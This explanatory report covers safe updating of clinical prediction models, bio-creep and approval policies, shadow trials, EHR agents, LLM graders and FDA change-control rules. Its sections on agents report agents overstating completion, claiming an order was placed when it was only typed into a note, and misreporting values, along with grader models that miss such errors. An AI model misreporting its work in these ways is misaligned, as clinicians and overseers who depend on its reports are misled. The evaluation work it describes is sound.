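Developers usually try several candidate updates. Suppose they try 20, none truly better than the current version, and each measured difference in AUROC varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. If these errors are independent, the highest-scoring candidate will appear about 0.019 better than the current version on average. The gain will disappear with new patients, because the developers picked the candidate that happened to score highest on one set of records.

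*BRIDGE*, a preprint (Sunaryono, 2026), tested the rule of accepting any update that beats the current model on the data used to choose it. In five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the current model on separate data. The share was 38% to 64% among updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% among those with an apparent gain above two points.

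The preprint's remedy is to divide the data into three parts, choose an update using two of them and test it on the third, then repeat the process with each of the other parts as the test. Software resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if at least 95% of the resampled gains exceed a minimum. On past data from 12 clinical tasks, this reduced the share of false improvements from 20% to zero. But the tasks came from only six sources, and the reduction was not statistically significant across sources.

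The bias grows if developers reuse the same test set for every later update. Even if they never see the records, they learn from each result which changes happened to suit those patients. Fresh data would solve this, but if a test needs 200 septic patients, the invented hospital has to wait ten weeks for each new set.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who tested 50 changes on the same 100 records. The developer started from the best possible model, so no change could improve it. Each test allowed a 10% error rate, and the developer won approval for at least one inferior version in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

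To prevent this, the team tells the developer only whether an update passed. It also sets an error budget, a limit on the chance of approving any bad update in the series. Because the developer's next update may depend on all the earlier answers, even yes-or-no answers allow 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests for 15 updates. A Bonferroni correction that divided a 10% budget among them would leave almost nothing for each. Feng and colleagues therefore give more of the budget to likely sequences and reuse the share of any update that passes. If two updates start with 5% each and the first passes, the second can use the full 10%.

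In a second simulation, with 800 test records and mostly useful updates, an average of 2 of 15 possible updates passed under the Bonferroni correction. Under the best of the new methods, 5.5 passed, and the final AUROC was 0.80 instead of 0.75. This method requires developers to specify in advance how they would update the model if they received no test results. The closer they stay to that plan, the easier it is for a good update to pass. In a trial on intensive care records with 500 test admissions, the methods ranked in the same order but differed less.

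Test data can become outdated even with an error budget. In the invented hospital, records from before the laboratory change contain no results with the new code, so a model that does not process the code would still pass a test on those records.

### Bio-creep and approval policies

If each new version's AUROC can be up to 0.01 below the last, the first update can lower it from 0.85 to 0.84, the second to 0.83, and the tenth to 0.75, without any update breaking the rule. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this gradual loss bio-creep in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The term comes from drug trials in which each new drug could be slightly worse than the one before.

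A loss of 0.01 at every step is the worst case. A proper non-inferiority test at the 5% level would pass a version that is exactly 0.01 worse only one time in 20, so ten such approvals in a row are very unlikely. But with enough data, versions that are 0.005 worse would often pass, and 20 such updates would add up to the same loss as ten that are each 0.01 worse. If the rule uses only the measured difference, without allowing for chance, a version that is 0.01 worse passes about half the time.

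The study compared six approval policies in simulations. An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity, specificity or both, and reduced neither by more than 0.05. In the first simulation below, each proposed version lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the measure that fell alternated from one version to the next. In the second, each proposed version raised both measures by 0.04.

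| Policy | Rule for approving an update | Final sensitivity, slowly worsening proposals | Average sensitivity over time, much better proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never approve | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Blind | Always approve | Not reported | 0.79 |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the original | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the latest version | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| BAC | Acceptable compared with every approved version, within an error budget | 0.78 | 0.75 |
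| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements add to the budget | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Only the last two policies both allow updates and guarantee an error rate. BAC (bad approval count) limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. The study set this limit at 0.2 per window of 15 update rounds, or an average of one bad approval every five windows. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test is outside the window. BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) limits bad approvals in proportion to the number of proven improvements, so a developer with a good record can move faster. It suits a hospital that can tolerate an occasional decline if the model improves on average.

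Reset allowed bio-creep because it compared each version only with the last. Baseline avoided bio-creep in this simulation. But when proposals first improved and then alternately declined and improved, Baseline approved versions far worse than the best one so far, because they were still better than the poor original. Its final sensitivity was 0.75, compared with 0.80 for Reset, BAC and BABR. Comparing an update with both the original and the latest version partly guards against both problems.

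The guarantees delay improvements. In the simulation with large improvements, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.80, but BAC's average along the way was 0.037 lower than Blind's. If the invented hospital's sensitivity were that much lower over 20 monthly rounds, it would miss about 64 more sepsis cases. The gap was larger when software retrained a model on a growing dataset, at 0.825 for BAC and 0.922 for Blind. Blind, which approves every update, worked well there only because the proposed updates were usually good.

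*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) treats the same trade-off as a scheduling problem. Its method sets update times in advance to maximize value while limiting the expected number of unsafe updates. These schedules did better than updating at regular intervals under the same estimated limit.

The guarantees of BAC and BABR depend on a stable population, which is their biggest weakness. In a simulation where the better of two versions changed over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the original model without updates. Hospitals usually update models because something has changed, so this failure matters more than the successes in a stable population. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

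*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method that allows for changes in the population. Software tries a range of approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a completely wrong prediction and 0.10 for declining, and the safety margin is 0.02, the average penalty stays at or below 0.12. However, the software can meet this limit by declining to score most patients, which would make it useless to a ward. The guarantee also requires correct outcome labels and a known limit on how much the data can change at each step, which a sudden change such as a new laboratory system could exceed.

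### Updating after every outcome

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, adjust a model continually instead of approving whole versions. The simplest form of their method, BLR, corrects the original score with an intercept and a slope:

1. Start with the intercept and slope that fit an initial set of patients, and a normal distribution that describes the uncertainty about them.
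2. For each new patient, average the corrected risk over the plausible values.
3. When the outcome is known, use Bayes' rule to give more weight to the values that predicted it well.
4. Use the new distribution for the next patient.

A variant called MarBLR allows the right correction to change at any step, so it adapts faster but is more sensitive to random variation. Both methods can also include extra inputs or combine the original model with a continually retrained one.

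The team measures safety by the average log loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what actually happened. It calls any increase over the original model's loss Type I regret, and the gap from the best series of corrections in hindsight Type II regret. Frequent updates tend to raise the first and lower the second. For BLR with d coefficients and T patients, the limit on Type I regret is proportional to

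(d / T) · ln(1 + T / d)

For two coefficients, this expression falls from 0.022 after 500 patients to 0.003 after 5,000. For 40 coefficients, it is still 0.039 after 5,000 patients, so the guarantee is most useful for small corrections. Unlike the guarantees for BAC and BABR, the guarantee holds no matter how the population changes.

The researchers tested the methods on 108,002 admissions to the University of California San Francisco's hospitals from 2012 to 2020. The model predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with COPD, a chronic lung disease, as happened in 2,756 admissions. The team fitted the original model to the first 2,500 admissions and set the method so that the loss could exceed the original's by at most 5%. Correcting only the intercept and slope lowered the calibration error (0 is perfect) from 1.53 to 0.69 with BLR and 0.45 with MarBLR. Combining the original with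 a continually retrained model also raised the AUROC from 0.904 to about 0.925. Retraining alone reached 0.924, but with worse calibration and no performance guarantee.

However, the guarantee covers only the average over time and over all patients. In a simulation with two groups, a shared MarBLR correction left a calibration error of 0.59 in the smaller group and 0.18 in the larger. The method also needs true outcomes, which a model's own alerts can change. The analysis assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. If outcomes arrived a week late at the invented hospital, the model would make about 500 predictions before the first correction.

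The guarantee has another limit when a data feed is faulty, because it compares the updated model with the original on the same inputs. If half the creatinine results are missing, both models perform worse, and an update can satisfy the guarantee while its corrections hide the fault.

Other automatic systems update only when performance falls. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, the models updated when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 0.03. Updating reduced that gap by about 0.10 compared with no updating.

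### Shadow mode and limited release

Tests on past records can miss faults that appear at once in live data. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, when it ran in shadow mode. The team found changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney was blocked and in the image format. After corrections, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of live data.

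Hospitals use such trials in different ways. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a London children's hospital ran a model silently on 1,052 admissions over six months and checked its accuracy monthly. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a British team used shadow results to choose settings and prepare the safety case, the written argument that a system is safe to use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, finds that methods for silent evaluation still vary and lack a common standard.

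Shadow mode can also favour a new version unfairly when an older one is already in use. In the earlier example, the current version flags 16 of 20 septic patients a week and treatment prevents 4 of those cases, so its recorded sensitivity is 75% (12 of 16). Suppose the new version also flags 16 of the 20 patients, including 14 whom the current version flagged and 2 whom it missed. If treatment was equally effective for all the patients the current version flagged, the new version will appear to catch 12.5 of the 16 recorded cases (78%). It looks better, although the two versions are equally sensitive, because doctors acted only on the current version's alerts.

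A limited release shows how clinicians respond to the new version. It also allows a comparison with other wards over the same weeks, so staff are less likely to mistake the effects of a bad winter for a fault in the update. But it gathers evidence slowly. If the new version misses 40% of septic patients instead of 20%, detecting the change takes about 36 septic patients, according to the earlier sample size formula. The whole hospital sees that many in less than two weeks, but wards with a tenth of the patients need 18 weeks. Either way, the update causes about seven extra missed cases before there is enough evidence to detect the change.

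The limited release does reduce harm when the delay depends on time rather than the number of patients. If labels take another week to arrive, the faulty version misses about four more cases during that week after a full release, but fewer than one after a limited release. The limited release also reduces harm when an engineer can identify the fault in a day, regardless of the number of patients.

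Simulations and past records support the approval policies and BLR, but they cannot show whether patients benefit when a hospital uses them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. A randomised trial is difficult because the model may change before the trial ends. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose comparing patients whose risk scores fall just above and just below the threshold for treatment. To allow for updates, analysts also calculate the scores patients would have received from earlier versions of the model.

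In one simulation, the threshold changed every 100 patients after the first 400. The method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. The method measures the benefit only for patients near the threshold, and hospitals can use it only if they can reconstruct the scores from past models and thresholds.

### What rollback cannot undo

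Restoring an old version changes future scores but not the treatment patients have already received. Patients the faulty version missed may still need antibiotics, and others may be taking antibiotics they don't need. The hospital should record the model version with every score so that staff can list the affected patients and review their charts.

The faulty version can also influence later models. In Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues' framework, one patient's treatment can affect another's predicted risk because software updates the model with the first patient's outcome. If the invented hospital restores the old model but later retrains it on outcomes from the faulty period, some of the faulty version's effects return.

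The old version may no longer fit the data feed either. Suppose that after the new model's release, the laboratory starts sending every creatinine result under code 14682-9. The previous version reads only 2160-0, so restoring it would leave the model without a creatinine result for any patient. Similarly, if engineers move a unit conversion from the model's code to the feed, an older version that still performs it will divide by 88.4 a second time and turn a creatinine of 1 milligram per decilitre into 0.011.

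The approval policies in the bio-creep study never return to an older version, so their guarantees don't cover a rollback. A hospital can prepare for one by running the previous version in shadow mode after each release and checking its inputs whenever the data feed changes. If that version no longer works, clinicians need another fallback, such as an older sepsis score they can calculate from the chart.

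## Language models and agents that use record software

The models described so far read fixed fields and return a number. A language model reads and writes free text, such as a nurse's note or a discharge summary. An agent is a language model connected to other software to carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up a potassium result and then ordering a replacement dose. Both can behave differently after a change that affects no coded field, and their answers may sound just as confident as before.

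### Changes to the text, the prompt and the model

Suppose the invented hospital uses a language model to read admission notes and mark patients with a suspected infection. The model's answer depends on the note, the prompt (the developers' standing instructions), any documents that software retrieves and adds to the prompt, and the model version. If a new note template prints "Sepsis screen: not done" by default, the word "sepsis" appears in all 500 notes a week, and the model may mark more patients. If the hospital revises its antibiotic guideline but leaves the old one in the document store, the model may follow either. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, warns that slightly rephrasing a request can change the response, and that nobody can test every input.

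The company that makes a medical product usually did not train the underlying model. In a 2026 discussion paper covering generative AI, the FDA notes that such a company may have little control over the model but remains responsible for the device. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), suppliers can replace a hosted model without changing the address that customers' software calls, and they rarely state in their release notes what got worse.

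Measurements of such updates come from general software, not hospitals. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 on the same prompts. Most updates changed little or helped, but performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. Nobody had asked for skimmable text, but users may have relied on it. Similarly, a hospital's model might always list allergies in discharge summaries without being prompted to, then stop after an update.

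### Programming interfaces and screens

An agent can reach the record in two ways. With a programming interface such as FHIR, it sends structured requests to read or write data. With the screen, it receives screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard as a clerk would, which is sometimes the only option because older systems have no suitable interface. The same change can affect the two kinds of agent very differently:

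| Change | Agent using a programming interface | Agent using the screen |
|---|---|---|
| A button moves | No effect | May click the wrong control, often without an error message |
| A field gets a new label on the screen | No effect | May fill in a similar field, and the form still saves |
| The interface drops or renames a field | The request fails visibly, or the value is missing without an error | No effect unless the screen changes too |
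| The laboratory adds a code | A search for the old code returns fewer results, without an error | Still sees the results, perhaps in other units |
| A list opens with a date filter | No effect | A partial list looks complete |

Which route is safer depends on the change. In the creatinine example, an agent that searches under the old code gets only half the results, with no warning, while one that reads the chart sees them all but might misinterpret the units.

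Agents that work through the screen are less accurate than those that use database queries or FHIR requests, even when nothing changes. In *MedUIGym*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, attempt the same 601 tasks both ways in a simulated EHR. It solved 173 tasks only with queries or requests and 81 only through the screen. On one group of task collections, its average score was 64.7 with queries or requests and 44.7 through the screen. On the other group, the scores were 69.3 and 43.5. A second language model reviewed the 601 screen runs and found interface errors in 156. In 98 of those 156, the agent had acted on the wrong control or the wrong record.

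Stronger models do better, but mainly on short tasks. The best model in the same study, GPT-6.1 Terra, completed all 30 sampled simple tasks, such as finding the latest magnesium result, but only one of ten full clinical workflows. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 135 administrative tasks in simulated hospital and insurance software. GPT-5.4 completed 82.8% of the individual steps but only 26.7% of the whole tasks (36 of 135), and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 36.3% of the whole tasks.

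Bedi and colleagues say that their test does not capture interfaces that change over time. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested such changes outside medicine, giving agents the same 231 tasks on six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, modelled on different eras of web design. Agents that used screenshots were vulnerable to the changes. Agents that read the page's text became brittle after training on a single version, but training on several versions raised one small model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%. These redesigns were larger than most EHR upgrades, so the results indicate which agents are fragile, but not how often a hospital's agent would fail.

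Smaller changes can also make a recorded list of clicks out of date, even when the task and the data stay the same. *SKILL.nb* (2026) shows how the control for opening a project's history moved across three versions of GitLab, a tool for programmers. In the oldest version, the user clicked on a count of past changes, while later versions had a button in different places.

### When an agent works around the change

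A fixed script usually stops when it cannot find a button, whereas a language model agent looks for another way to do the task. This lets the agent keep working after many redesigns, but it can also lead the agent to do something slightly different from what the user asked. If an upgrade moves "New order" into a menu, the agent might find "Reorder" and copy last month's dose. Or it might type the order into a note, where the pharmacy will never see it, and report that the drug has been ordered.

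A case from Qiao and colleagues shows how hard such errors are to notice. The agent had to compile a patient's full contraceptive history, but its search for one drug kept a 2018 to 2020 date filter from an earlier search. It later cleared the filter but didn't repeat the search. With a direct query, the agent had retrieved implant records going back to 2012, yet both answers earned the same score.

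Timing causes further errors in general software. In one task in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a page shifted after the agent had looked at it, so the agent clicked where the button had been. In another, a security code changed from 5858 to 2860 while the agent was reasoning, and the agent entered the old code. A patient list that re-sorts when a new result arrives could cause the same kind of mistake in an EHR. *WorldGUI* (2025) reports that desktop agents often misread a screen that differs from its default view, such as a partly completed form.

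An agent's own report is a poor check on whether it finished a task. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on mock websites. One agent reported finishing every task, but it had finished only 59% according to the sites' logs. The tests can also change a single control, such as replacing a pop-up calendar with a typed date, but the paper does not publish separate scores for the two versions.

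### Replaying a fixed set of cases

The most direct way to detect whether a change to a system alters its behaviour is to give it the same cases before and after. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures, which software reruns whenever the supplier, model version, prompt, retrieval method or document collection changes. The wording of the answers may differ, so the software checks that they meet requirements, such as containing no new factual errors. A discharge summary, for example, might have to list every allergy in the chart.

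An updated language model, like a retrained risk model, can improve on average while getting worse on some cases. Suppose the old version handles 180 of 200 cases correctly and the new one 184. The new version may have corrected 14 cases and introduced errors in 10 others, and a clinician should read those 10 before release. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this pattern in general models. No single measure, such as the model's confidence, predicted across all types of task which answers would get worse, so reviewing only the least confident answers would not be reliable.

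The same agent can succeed on a case in one run and fail in the next, which complicates the comparison. If it solves each case 90% of the time, two runs of an unchanged agent will disagree on 18% of cases, or 36 of 200. The variation can be much greater. When Qiao and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash 16 times on each of 261 screen tasks, it solved 78.8% at least once but only 11.3% every time. Repeating each case helps, but even a drop from nine successes in ten runs to five could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The hospital should therefore look for patterns across similar cases.

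The test software must also behave like the real EHR. *MedAgentBench* (2025), a widely used test with 300 clinical tasks and the records of 100 patients, does not save the orders that agents submit. It checks only that an order has a readable format, then reports success to the agent. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), agents submitted 189 requests for tests or referrals over 1,000 runs, and the record server contained none of them afterwards. A replay in MedAgentBench can reveal a wrong dose but not an order that the hospital's upgraded software would reject. To find those orders, a hospital needs a test copy of its own EHR.

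### Tracking the text and reading samples

Frozen cases contain old notes, so a replay cannot detect a new template. The hospital has to monitor the incoming text as well. Software can track the number of notes each day, their average length, their headings and the share that mention certain words. In the example above, the share of notes containing "sepsis" might jump from 6% to 100% on the day the template changes. The tests for data shift described earlier also work on text once software has turned it into numbers, as with the emergency call notes from Valencia. If the hospital records the versions of the prompt, documents and model with every answer, an engineer can see which of them changed when the answers did.

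These counts don't measure whether answers are right. To check that, clinicians can compare a random sample of summaries with the patients' charts, because a reader can't tell from the summary alone that a diagnosis is missing. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error, a weekly sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 150 summaries, or 15 hours of work at six minutes each. A hospital could review a small sample in ordinary weeks and a larger one after a change.

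### Grading by another model

A second language model can read every answer, which is why developers often use one as a grader. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how often such graders are wrong. The study took 193 correct runs of tasks from or modelled on MedAgentBench and inserted a single error into copies of them, which produced 416 faulty runs. Six graders then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. The table gives the percentage of errors that each method detected when the graders could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the EHR's responses:

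| Inserted error | Fixed rules | Average grader | Majority of six graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 30 | 99 | 100 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100 | 78 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Value misreported | 70 | 49 | 35 |
| Order reported but never placed | 100 | 80 | 90 |
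| Wrong code | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| All errors | 71 | 84 | 87 |

The information available to the grader mattered more than its instructions. Graders given only the final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When graders were also given the actions and the EHR's responses, false alarms fell to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning made graders worse at detecting misreported values, perhaps because a plausible explanation misled them. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the grader had identified a value that contradicted the record but still passed the run.

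Medical training did not help MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, which missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the ordinary Gemma 3 missed none. False alarms are also a problem. If 1% of an agent's runs are faulty, only a quarter of the best grader's warnings would be correct.

Together, the rules and the majority of graders detected 97% of the errors, which is a good reason to use both. But the study cannot measure how often the rules raise false alarms, because Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had passed them. All the errors were artificial, and the tasks were short. Grading free text may be harder. Ghafouri cites work by Fox and colleagues in which graders of AI-written clinical notes noticed added or altered content but detected omissions little better than chance.

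A hospital should therefore validate a grader on a large enough sample of its own kind of text. In Bedi and colleagues' check of a grader, 56 of 60 verdicts (93.3%) agreed, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 84% to 97%. The grader is itself a language model, and its supplier can update it. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that new versions changed verdicts on search results, and that prompts requiring a rigid series of steps made this worse. If scores drop after a grader update, the hospital can have the new grader re-mark some old answers. If those scores drop too, the grader has changed rather than the system it monitors.

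### Fixing the version, limiting access and stopping

Where the supplier allows it, a hospital or manufacturer can stay on a fixed model version, so that the model changes only when they choose. This does not protect against new templates or documents, and it lasts only until the supplier retires the version. The replacement needs the same tests as any other update, including the replay and a period in shadow mode. These have to finish before the retirement date, because the old version cannot be restored afterwards. Restoring an old version can also cause problems. In the study of search results, returning to an older model sometimes spoiled more verdicts than the upgrade had.

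Limiting an agent to reading prevents it from placing a wrong order. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), agents use separate tools for reading and writing, and without the writing tools they could not order drugs or tests, make referrals, book appointments or message patients. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) restricts access further. Its main tools open one patient's record at a time, and it logs each use of a limited, read-only route to the underlying database. A read-only agent can still do harm if it misreports a value and a doctor acts on it. In one run by Qiao and colleagues, a patient was taking 30 breaths a minute, but the agent reported 18, the upper limit of the normal range printed beside the result.

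An agent that writes through the screen can check its surroundings before each order:

1. Confirm the patient's name and date of birth.
2. Confirm that the expected fields, units and filters are on the screen.
3. Take a new screenshot immediately before saving, in case something has moved.
4. Read the saved order back from the record, preferably through a programming interface.

If any check fails, the agent stops and passes the task to a person. Ordinary software should make the comparison where it can, since the agent may explain away a mismatch.

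A strict rule will also stop tasks that would have ended well. Of the 156 runs with interface errors in Qiao and colleagues' study, 53 still earned full credit. In one, the agent clicked the notes field instead of Save on a vaccine order, detected that the form was still open and then clicked Save. A hospital could let the agent recover this way on reading tasks, but for drug orders an unnecessary stop is usually less harmful than a wrong dose. After a redesign, however, every order may fail the checks at once, and staff would then have to enter them all by hand. Running the agent on a test copy of the new EHR version before the upgrade gives engineers time to update the checks.

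## United States rules on automatic updates

In the United States, a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to make significant changes to a clinical model if the software is legally a medical device. The manufacturer can get permission for each change separately or through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA does not review updates to other software, so manufacturers can change it more quickly.

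### Which clinical software is a device

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA revised its interpretation of this exclusion on 6 January 2026, replacing its 2022 guidance. The current text, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), followed on 29 January with a small correction. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

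1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

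The sepsis model at the invented hospital is a device by this test. The guidance's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alerts a health professional. This software fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because a nurse who has to act urgently has little time to check the reasoning. The guidance is not binding, but a supplier would struggle to distinguish an ordinary sepsis alert from this example.

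Other models are harder to classify. A single creatinine result is medical information, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings form a pattern, so software that uses them to warn of a patient's decline is a device. The prediction period also matters. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also does not intend to enforce them for a model that predicts death within 90 days of a lung transplant, but it treats a model that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as a device. The VA's score for admission or death within 90 days resembles both the transplant model and the heart failure model.

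Under a policy of enforcement discretion, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. The software may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change its policy.

All the models described earlier that read scans are devices. But software that assembles discharge papers from a patient's record can fall outside the definition of a device if staff can check the basis for what it writes, so a language model that drafts discharge summaries might not need FDA review.

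An update can change a product's legal status. For example, a hospital might use a non-device model that lists follow-up options for patients with a chronic illness. If the supplier adds heart tracings as an input, the model no longer meets the first criterion and becomes a device.

The fourth criterion also gives suppliers a reason to reveal some data faults. The FDA recommends that the software alert its user to missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. A doctor who saw "no creatinine result" beside a recommendation but found a result in the chart might report the fault. The FDA's recommendation would not help with wrong values that look plausible, such as a weight recorded in pounds instead of kilograms.

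Software outside the device definition is still subject to other rules, including anti-discrimination law, negligence law, conditions for certified health record software, and hospital accreditation standards. These rules generally don't require anyone outside the hospital or supplier to approve an update before release.

### Section 515C

A manufacturer can bring a device to market in the United States by three main routes. A 510(k) notification shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices. After authorization, the manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any change that affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

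This rule suits a device that changes every few years, but a manufacturer that refits a model every few months could need a new submission each time. Congress created an alternative in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of FDA guidance by the consultancy Innolitics, explains that a change needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement if it is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has already cleared or approved. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

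The device must keep its intended use, and a device cleared through the 510(k) route must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. According to the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), section 515C covers all device types, and predetermined change control plans are optional. A manufacturer without a plan can submit each significant change separately.

The law also limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate. A competitor that uses the sepsis model as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a slightly worse update could become the standard for the next product without FDA review. An updated version can become a predicate after the FDA clears it in a later 510(k).

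Boussina and colleagues called San Diego's own thresholds for retraining COMPOSER a PCCP. But section 515C applies only to plans that the FDA has authorized together with a device, so an internal hospital plan has no effect under it.

### What a plan contains

The FDA issued its first final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025. In the later version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA still asks for a description of the changes, the methods for making them and an assessment of their impact. The guidance covers the same three routes to market. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it also explains labelling and quality system duties and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission.

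The earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out the parts of a plan in detail. The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The guidance recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, a manufacturer could test a plan to refit the existing coefficients on new admissions once a year, but "improve the model over time" would be too vague.

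Changes suitable for a plan include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting the same kind of input from another make of equipment, and adding a limited new input, such as age. A plan may also cover a specific group within the device's FDA-authorized population, once the manufacturer has enough data on that group. Most changes to the indications for use (the condition and patients a device is for) are unsuitable because the FDA would have difficulty judging their safety in advance.

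The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, keep test data away from developers, and replace records that no longer reflect current care.
- Re-training covers which parts of the model may change and what will trigger the process.
- Performance evaluation covers the tests, the measures and the acceptance criteria.
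- Update procedures cover how the manufacturer will release the new version, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The FDA gives three examples of triggers for re-training: a certain amount of new data, an observed drift and a fixed date. Its guidance doesn't prescribe a statistical test or threshold for drift, so the manufacturer has to propose both. A drift alarm can legally start re-training, but the new model must pass its evaluation before release. Re-training may be the wrong response to an alarm, as the creatinine fault showed.

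The evaluation should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose the sepsis model starts with an AUROC of 0.80, and its plan allows a loss of 0.01 from the latest version and 0.02 from the original. Two updates could lower the AUROC to 0.79 and then 0.78, but a third loss of 0.01 would exceed the limit for loss from the original. Comparison with the original therefore limits this gradual loss, or bio-creep, but it is less effective if the original no longer works well. After the laboratory change, for example, even a poor update could outperform an original that misses half the creatinine results.

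The FDA also asks how manufacturers will prevent bias if they reuse test data, the problem Feng and colleagues addressed with an error budget. The guidance lets manufacturers choose the method.

If a new version fails its evaluation, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, presumably something like a fault in the test computer. This exception is reasonable, but using it freely could weaken the test. For example, an update that should fail but has a 5% chance of passing one test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

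In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests control the risks. It compares the unchanged device to versions with one change each, and considers how the changes affect each other and what effect they have together.

The creatinine example has such an interaction. The mapping correction and the intercept shift would each pass a test on the weekly total, and only assessing them together would reveal that the model with both changes predicts 31 cases instead of 20.

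### Automatic and local updates

A plan must state whether people or software will implement each change. The FDA calls an update manual if any step requires human input, action, review or a decision. The guidance permits plans for automatic updates but describes them as more complex. For these plans, the FDA weighs the device's benefits and risks and the agency's own experience with such plans. It encourages manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying, and suggests "boundaries or guardrails" to define the range of permitted updates.

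Suppose the sepsis model's plan lets software shift the intercept by at most 0.2 a month, which multiplies every patient's odds by at most 1.22. In the earlier example with the lost high results, completing the false correction would take a total shift of 0.49, so the monthly limit would slow it but not prevent it. The model's predicted total would rise from 12.5 cases a week to 15.1 after one month, 18.3 after two and 19.9 after three, when the correction would be complete.

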